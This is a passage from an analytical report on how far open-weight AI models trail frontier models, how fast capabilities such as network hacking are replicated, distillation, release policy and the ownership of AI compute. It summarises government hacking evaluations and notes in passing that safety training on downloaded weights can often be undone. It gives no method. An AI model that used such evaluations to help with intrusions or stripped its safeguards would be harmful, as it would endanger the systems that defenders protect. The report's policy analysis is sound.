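| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight model on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 if the follower must score strictly higher (8 points) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 hacking tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for models from January to September 2025 |
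| CAISI, July 2026 | 15 benchmarks, with a separate hacking scale | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall and 4 on hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking version of the Epoch index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 64 days at release and 93 on 3 December; 175 and 177 |

Differences in counting rules explain part of the spread. Epoch's May figure is four or six months, depending only on how it treats statistical ties. The gap in points is more consistent with the longer figure. The frontier gained about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a gap of eight points is roughly seven months of progress.

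Averaging the lag over days also gives a longer figure than measuring it at release, so Epoch's daily average and Raschka's 64 days can both be right. If open-weight developers released a leading model every three months, each two months behind the frontier at release, the lag would grow from two months to five before each new release and average three and a half.

For defenders, the lag at release is the more useful figure, and it is a worst case. Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in Epoch's table to reach its own score, and also the first to reach the 150 points of GPT-5, which had been available for 256 days. The 153-day lag is the shortest wait for any score that Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to reach.

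Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private benchmarks. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model passed each threshold an open-weight model did too. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones, probably because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to tests they can see. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate of the gap may be too low.

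GLM-5.2 fits the pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software repairs, CAISI scored it at 75.3 per cent, close behind GPT-5.5's 81.0. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it got 41.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78.0. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Some of that difference may arise because PortBench is a different kind of task. The private figure of 8 to 10 months may also be somewhat high because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where hosting faults can lower scores. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers.

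Estimates conflict on whether the lag is longer in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on hacking than overall, while Epoch's figures imply the reverse. Timing may explain some of the conflict. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump, and a lag measured while their developers were still trying to do so would be longer.

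It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found it narrowing on hacking. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, but that change is smaller than the difference made by its rule for ties. A single threshold crossing on these indicators deserves little weight until a second measurement using the same method confirms it.

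AISI's tests also give each model the same amount of computation, so they don't account for price. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse per attempt, but $85 would buy about 70 attempts with it. For attackers who can retry cheaply, the effective lag is probably shorter than the measured one. In practice, though, repeated attempts risk detection, which the tests don't capture because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

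In the hospital example, which used invented figures, hospitals were safe only if the open-weight lag exceeded eight months. The 2025 range of 6 to 10 months straddled that threshold, and all the 2026 hacking estimates fall below it. The same set of measurements can therefore look healthy for competition between companies, with rivals two months apart, and unhealthy for defence.

### The lead nobody outside can see

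All of these estimates compare public models, but laboratories also have unreleased models, some of them stronger than anything on sale. Epoch AI notes that laboratories may hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its index leaves out any model without enough public results. The public frontier is therefore a lower bound on the real one.

Followers hold models back too. When AISI published its estimate, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but not yet released the weights. So the correction has two parts:

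real lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

The release delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. Developers sometimes announce a model before releasing it, and the time between the two dates gives a minimum for the delay. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and made it available to developers on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The figure is rough because OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. If the leader's delay was 117 days, the follower's was 30 and the public lag was 153, the real lag would be 153 + 117 − 30 = 240 days.

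Results from unreleased systems are another kind of evidence. Epoch's May 2026 table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician with a date, the label "Unreleased" and no index score. Such a result shows that a capability existed by a certain date, but not how long the laboratory had had it or what else the system could do. Laboratories also choose which results to publish.

Outsiders have no comparable way to put an upper limit on how long a company has held back a model. Competition sets a weak limit, since a company with rivals two months behind loses customers by holding back a better model. That pressure is weaker when the company is holding back for safety, or when the model is more valuable inside the company than on the market. Testing institutes with early access could help by publishing, after each release, the date they first received the model.

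The hidden lead makes the balance between companies less favourable to a distributed path, because the leader is further ahead than it looks. It can help defence, but only if the developer uses the delay to warn people. For example, a laboratory that shares a new hacking model with software maintainers four months before release gives them four more months to prepare.

### A lead that compounds

A hidden lead would matter much more if it helped the leader pull further ahead, as the dominance doctrine holds. The lag between frontier and follower models would be slow to reflect this.

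Suppose the frontier gains one point of capability a month and followers are five months behind, or five points. On 1 January the leader's research becomes three times as fast, while followers continue as before. By 1 June the leader has gained 15 points and the followers five, so the point gap has grown from five to 15. But the followers have only just reached the level the frontier had on 1 January, so the lag is still five months. By the end of the year the point gap is 29 and the lag is still under ten months. A point gap that widens while the lag holds steady is therefore an early sign of a compounding lead, if both measurements use the same edition of the index.

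An outside evaluator could also test the cause directly by giving a model a budget for experiments, asking it to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it has not seen, and recording what share of the human method's gain the model's method achieves.

A low share would be evidence that no lead was already compounding through invention alone. It would be weaker evidence about the speed of research, because an AI can make human researchers faster by writing code and running experiments, even if it has no original ideas. The developers might also have had better models than the ones tested.

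The share of the human gain that a model achieves would be a good measure to track over time because it is hard to game and easy to set a threshold for. An observer might say the path is closing if a model that has not seen the human method reaches half of that method's gain. But each test works only until the human method is published. Later models then learn it in training, and nobody can tell whether a model's result reflects invention or training data. Testers therefore need a new, unpublished method every time.

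### Whether the gap has to shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will close the gap even if the largest companies keep outspending everyone. Their starting point is an empirical law that relates a language model's loss L (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) to its training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

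No amount of compute reduces the error below 1.7, but each tenfold increase cuts the error above that level by about 30 per cent.

They then compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times more compute per dollar each year) and better algorithms (2.8 times). Only the frontier developer also raises its spending, by about 3.6 times a year. The meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9 times a year and the frontier developer's about 14 times. The difference in loss, as a share of the removable error they both started with, is

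3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

where t is in years. It starts at zero, peaks at about 24 per cent after a little over three years, falls to about 10 per cent after ten, and is near 1 per cent after twenty. By the tenth year the frontier developer would be spending more than 300,000 times as much for that 10 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the advantage is large a "governance window", in which regulators have only a few developers to deal with.

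They acknowledge that the law describes prediction of human text, while models now also learn by trial and error and from data they generate themselves. They also note that a small difference in ability can decide who wins a contest between opponents. In their own data, one benchmark showed cheap models converging on the best, but the gap looked constant or growing when they used model size as a stand-in for training compute.

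Three of the same people, with new co-authors, returned to the question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) and show that whether two developers' scores converge depends on the measure. If the measure has a maximum, such as a benchmark out of 100, the scores must converge because both developers eventually approach it. If it has no maximum, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Several common measures grow faster than that.

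The gap between models in a single ability can close or persist depending on how the ability is measured. Suppose an engineer wants a coding assistant to finish tasks of a fixed length correctly. The best possible result is 100 per cent, so in time a cheap model will do nearly as well as an expensive one. Another engineer wants the longest task that an assistant can finish reliably, which has no maximum, so the expensive model stays ahead. Similarly, accuracy stops at 100 per cent, but the number of nines in it (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent) has no limit. Fogelson and colleagues note that capability indices built with item response theory rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so models' scores on them need not converge. The gap on the Epoch index can therefore stay steady in points while the gaps on most of its component benchmarks vanish.

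This dispute affects the lag less, because the lag depends only on which model scored higher and when. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it, at least until the models reach a ceiling and tie. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, a developer with a constant budget would fall nearly six months further behind every year, even as the difference in loss shrank to zero.

Open-weight models have done much better than that. On Raschka's scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Their developers have raised their budgets, and they learn from the leaders' methods and outputs, which helps more when they are replicating a single capability. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that they save a lot of compute. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above xAI's Grok 4 about 200 days after it, with roughly one-eightieth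 of the training compute, though Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative.

The threat should determine whether to use a bounded or an unbounded measure. A hospital is in danger once a freely available model can break into its systems, and a better frontier model does not help it. A pass-or-fail test suits that threat, and the scores of frontier and follower models should converge on it. A state that fears a rival's military AI cares about relative strength, which may have no ceiling, so it should watch the point gap on an index that keeps rising.

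## Measuring how long a new capability takes to be replicated

Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key general benchmarks but fell well short of them in hacking. In May 2026, ten weeks before its release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cited the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. A week later, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

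Replication time is the time from the first demonstration of a specific capability to its first independent match. The lag instead measures how long ago the frontier was at a follower's current level. Because replication time is measured forward from the demonstration, it is still unknown for the many capabilities that nobody has independently matched.

An observer has to fix the test, the pass mark and the starting date before anyone tries to replicate the capability. The public demonstration is usually the right starting date for judging defences, because most defenders learn of the capability then. But counting from that date understates the leader's head start. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

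### Four clocks

The *rival clock* measures how long another laboratory takes to match a new capability, whether or not that laboratory publishes its model. This helps show whether several actors stay capable.

The *open-weight clock* stops when anyone can download a model that matches the new capability. AISI notes that anyone who has a model's parameters can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

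The *consumer clock* stops when a matching model runs on an ordinary personal computer. The largest open-weight models need rented servers, so a cloud company has some chance of noticing abuse, but nobody has that chance when a model runs on a laptop.

The *use clock* stops when people rely on the capability for everyday work. It matters most for protective capabilities, since a tool that finds flaws in hospital software protects only the hospitals that use the tool.

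### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, on 20 January 2025. If R1 counts as a match, replication by a rival and replication by an open-weight model both took 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues ran the leading models on one set of benchmarks from that period and found R1 still 12.1 points short. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. Open-weight replication therefore took about four months if a match means coming close, or eight and a half if it means equal performance.

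The time a capability takes to reach consumer hardware depends even more on the pass mark. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released small models trained on R1's answers. One with 7 billion parameters, which a good laptop can run, scored 92.8 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97.3. It scored 55.5 against 79.8 on a harder mathematics competition, and 49.1 against 71.5 on graduate-level science questions. With a pass mark of "within five points of R1", the small model passed the easiest test immediately but failed the other two.

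Routine use took far longer. Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They also write that open-weight models became capable of many everyday coding jobs only in the summer of 2026. In July, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter. By that measure, routine use would have taken about 22 months, but the newer models do much more than reason, and OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Most people who use Claude, for instance, don't go through it.

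### From Mythos Preview to its followers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

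OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos within weeks. On 30 April, 23 days after Mythos was announced, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the network in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher on AISI's expert-level tasks, with 71.4 per cent against 68.6 for Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

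OpenAI cannot have copied Mythos Preview in 23 days. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes three months as a plausible length for a single training run. A replication time shorter than that mostly shows that the rival was already developing the same capability. That is good news for competition, but it gives little idea of how fast a developer starting from behind could replicate it.

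The target also moved. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before. The target should stay at what Mythos Preview did in April, because if it rose with each new version, the measurement would never end.

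Even with a fixed target, the date of the first open-weight match is in dispute:

- **26 June.** Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that it no longer mattered whether access to Mythos stayed restricted. The best open-weight hacker at the time, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 of the simulated network on average, so this was a forecast more than a match.
- **27 July.** Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by this date, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. Kimi K3 finished the network in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The security company Irregular also found it clearly better than GLM-5.2, but in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* it solved nothing in the hardest set.
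- **About the end of August.** Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights roughly 146 days after the Mythos announcement. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that by all measures this was the model that crossed the Mythos threshold.
- **Later, or not yet.** Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, counted back from August, gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counted back from October, when Epoch published the estimate, it gives a date close to the Mythos announcement.

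Ten attempts are too few to settle this. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. The average number of steps separates the models better, and on that measure Kimi K3 was nearer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview. The evidence that GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview is stronger. Epoch AI used it to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. But a published fix reveals where the flaw is, and Mythos Preview could also find flaws without that help.

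Defenders should use the shortest lag that a reasonable pass mark gives, 111 days, because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. A pass mark of 3 successes in 10 attempts is fairer for judging whether followers have really caught up, preferably with the rate measured over many more attempts.

| Clock | Reasoning, from 12 September 2024 | Finishing "The Last Ones", from 7 April 2026 |
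|---|---|---|
| Rival | 130 days at most | 23 days |
| Open-weight | 130 days (close) or 8.5 months (level) | 111 days (one success in ten); about 146 days on Lambert's judgement |
| Consumer | 130 days on easy mathematics; longer on harder tests | No known match after 242 days |
| Use | About 22 months | No reliable count |

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer hardware catch up with frontier models within a year. At the end of October 2026, its page on open-weight models had no newer figure. If the finding still holds, a model that runs on consumer hardware should match Mythos Preview by April 2027. The match could come later, because the finding predates models that work on their own for hours, and small models seem to lose difficult skills first, as the small versions of R1 did. It could also come sooner, because developers now have a much stronger reason to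 build small models that can do this kind of work.

### Counting the capabilities nobody has matched

An average of completed replication times is biased low, because the quick replications finish first. Suppose an observer tracks five capabilities. Followers matched three of them after 3, 5 and 7 months. Two are still unmatched, one after 4 months and the other after 8. The average and median of the completed times are both 5 months, but they leave out the capability that has already gone 8 months without a match.

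Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps each case in the calculation for as long as anyone has observed it. At each match, the observer multiplies the share still unmatched by

1 − (matches at that time ÷ capabilities under observation just before it)

| Month | Event | Under observation | Share still unmatched |
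|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Match | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 4 | Observation ends without a match | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Match | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 7 | Match | 2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 8 | Observation ends without a match | 1 | 0.27 |

The capability observed for only 4 months drops out of the calculation at that point and is not counted as matched. The median is month 7, the first month when the share still unmatched is half or less.

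The result is fragile because there are so few cases. If a follower matched the 4-month capability in its fifth month, two of the four capabilities under observation would be matched in the same month, lowering the share to 0.40 and the median to 5 months. The method also assumes that a capability whose observation has ended is no harder to match than the rest. This assumption fails if followers have given up on the hardest capabilities or if the newest ones are different in kind.

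Leaving out the unmatched cases can also create a false trend. If a capability first shown six months ago has been replicated, it took at most six months, so recent averages will look short even if nothing has changed. Cloutier and colleagues report that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They give 8.5 months for the reasoning era, then 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6 to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months for GLM-5.2 to pass GPT-5.2. A fall from 8.5 months to 6 is well short of a halving. The two recent intervals are sound because those gaps did close, but a list of closed gaps leaves out Mythos Preview's hacking, which no downloadable model had clearly matched when they published in August.

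The Kaplan-Meier estimate also shows whether useful capabilities have crossed the earlier example threshold, which happens when more than half are still unmatched at month 12. For a dangerous capability, the earliest match matters more than the median, because one downloadable model ends the preparation window.

### What makes replication fast or slow

Followers save time just by learning that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training compute.

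Researchers who change employers take methods with them, but they move toward the leading companies as well as away from them. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, while academics move to the companies with the most compute. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps poorer laboratories enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute. Smaller developers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would not need to if they could simply copy finished methods.

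Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from know-how. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and its training compute C. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

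The period term captures methods that spread to everyone, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times more compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance. The top model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model of the first, while shared methods were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same time. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, early threshold of ability fell 50-fold in about two years, and company know-how and shared methods contributed equally to that reduction.

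To replicate a capability, a follower only has to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, so a laboratory that can't overtake the leader can still match last year's capabilities cheaply. This is awkward for the distributed path because rivals need compute, which is concentrated, to protect their position at the frontier, while dangerous capabilities become cheap to replicate whoever owns the compute.

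The study is a limited guide to 2026. Its data end before the arrival of models that do long tasks on their own. It estimates compute by multiplying a model's size by the amount of text it was trained on, which probably misses much of the trial-and-error learning behind reasoning models. Its "secret sauce" also includes the use of stronger models as teachers, so some of what looks like a company's own skill may come from those models.

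### Distillation and the action against it

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that it lets a follower approach broad frontier ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It estimates that the reduction can be much larger for one narrow skill. The data needed is modest. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But developers generally still need large-scale trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning, and a leader can keep its best model off the market.

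On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum that described industrial-scale campaigns by entities based mainly in China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports action on the grounds that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI starts to speed up AI research. Congress took up bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a way to coordinate their response.

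Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) disputes the American charge against Chinese labs. It calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and puts "intellectual property theft" in quotation marks. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend money on their own experiments, which is some evidence that followers do not depend on distillation alone.

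The crackdown has had no visible effect on how fast followers progress. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out after the memorandum, and the last of them was 64 days behind the frontier at release. This is only weak evidence that the action failed, because developers may have collected their data before it began, and they might have been even closer to the frontier without the crackdown. Enforcement is also hard because detection relies mostly on patterns of use, not on anything visible in the finished model, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. As a rough comparison, ByteDance banned the practice in 2023, and smaller Chinese laboratories have since overtaken its best models. That fits the view that distillation helps a lot, but one company can fall behind for many reasons.

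A better test would compare how quickly followers match different skills. The public versions of leading American models have safeguards against offensive hacking, so their outputs should contain few good examples of it. If followers rely heavily on distillation, they should match freely available skills quickly and restricted ones slowly. Kimi K3 fits that pattern, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for its weak hacking. But the same pattern would appear if hacking simply needed more compute and practice. Tracking several restricted skills, some easy to learn and some hard, would help tell the explanations apart.

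### Whether developers release what they can build

How long a new capability takes to appear in an open-weight model depends on whether developers choose to publish weights, as well as on whether they can match the capability. A follower that matches it with a closed model ends the measurement of how long rivals take, but not of how long open-weight models take. Observers should therefore record whether each leading follower publishes its weights and, if so, how many days after announcing the model.

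*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The reason matters more than the length of the delay, since Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after release without citing safety. Two weeks is also much shorter than the nine months that hospitals needed in the invented example. Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but these protect only its own service, and people who run the downloaded model can leave them out.

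Some developers may stop publishing their models. Epoch AI saw Alibaba tilting towards closed releases in early 2026, and Meta, once the main American advocate of open weights, was reportedly planning a closed model with open versions "eventually". Baidu, by contrast, had moved towards open releases after R1. Because companies change course so often, one closed release is weak evidence of a lasting shift. A reasonable threshold would be three of the five strongest Chinese developers keeping their best model closed for a year. Such a shift would give defenders more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities but leave universities and smaller countries dependent on a few companies for useful ones.

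Governments can also lengthen the delay. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The draft therefore seems more likely to slow open-weight releases than to ban them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal. If the final list requires a licence for new open-weight releases, the days spent on licensing would lengthen the preparation window.

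## Measuring who owns and uses the compute

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It will pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceXAI, a rival developer, owns both sites. Nvidia designed the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made them. One could fairly attribute this compute to any of the four companies.

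Owners can refuse service, users can build and run models, and makers can cut off both. Each group's share can change while the others' shares stay the same. The rental of Colossus 1 moved the use of about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute from one developer to another without changing who owned it.

### Who makes the chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales volumes from chip companies' revenue, average prices and any shipment figures they disclose. It then converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

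Most of the 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

By this method, the companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of that total, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. Fabrication is the most concentrated stage. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so compute spread over dozens of countries and owners would still depend on one manufacturer.

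H100e measures a chip's rated processing speed but ignores its memory and its links to other chips, which also affect how well it runs AI agents through long tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents this way grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. An owner whose chips have unusually good memory therefore has more usable compute for this work than its share in H100e suggests.

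### Who owns them

Epoch AI combines three kinds of evidence to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips. Nvidia regularly discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Analysts estimate how that half divides among them. Epoch then checks the estimates against the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts attributed about 11 per cent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13 per cent. Epoch counts Google's and Amazon's custom chips as belonging to those companies.

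On these estimates, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter described the same change as a rise from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds, so the rise is more certain than the exact shares. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total and about eight percentage points below the example threshold of one-third for a single owner.

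Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the quarter that ended in January, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue fell. But shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Some of those chips may not belong to Google, because Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them directly to customers such as Anthropic. Any series that credits every TPU to Google would then overstate Google's share.

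National shares depend even more on what one counts, as estimates for China show:

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e | 8 to 9% |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, from customs records and domestic production | About 10% |
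| Chinese ownership in gigawatts of power | About 11% |
| Known large clusters, May 2025 | 15% |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates smuggled compute at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so the second row could be from about 7 to 13 per cent. The gigawatt figure, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, is about twice the first one because China's chips do less computing per watt. None of the ownership estimates includes compute that Chinese companies rent from clouds abroad. The United States is far ahead by every method, and customs records place 72 per cent of the compute there. China's own production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

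### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Google and Meta own a great deal, but much of it ranks advertisements and videos or serves Google's cloud customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out a different method for each developer.

Epoch estimates OpenAI's compute from the power capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Converting that to H100e depends on the mix of chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. One gigawatt therefore supports about 690,000 H100e if every chip is an H100, and 1.2 million if every chip is a GB200. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix follows Nvidia's sales with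 a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, and arrives at 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

Google DeepMind's figure comes from dividing up its parent's fleet. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 per cent was up and running, or 3.42 million. Google said that about half its compute served its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, so DeepMind's share was

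0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and its compute was about 1.58 million H100e. The two guesses are soft, and the 90 per cent range for the result is wide.

The figure for Anthropic is an estimate by a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo could be wrong.

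Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results for December 2025. The last two columns are calculated from its medians.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7% |
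| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 4% |
| Together | 6.13 | | 100% | 38% |

The 16 million in the last column is Epoch's reference figure for compute in operation at that date, which assumes that chips are first used one quarter after they are sold. If installation takes two quarters, the total in operation falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51 per cent. Their share of all 20 million H100e sold is 31 per cent. Epoch's judgement that the five used less than half of the world's AI compute is therefore probably right, but it would be wrong under the slowest installation assumption.

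### A concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, measures concentration as the sum of squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

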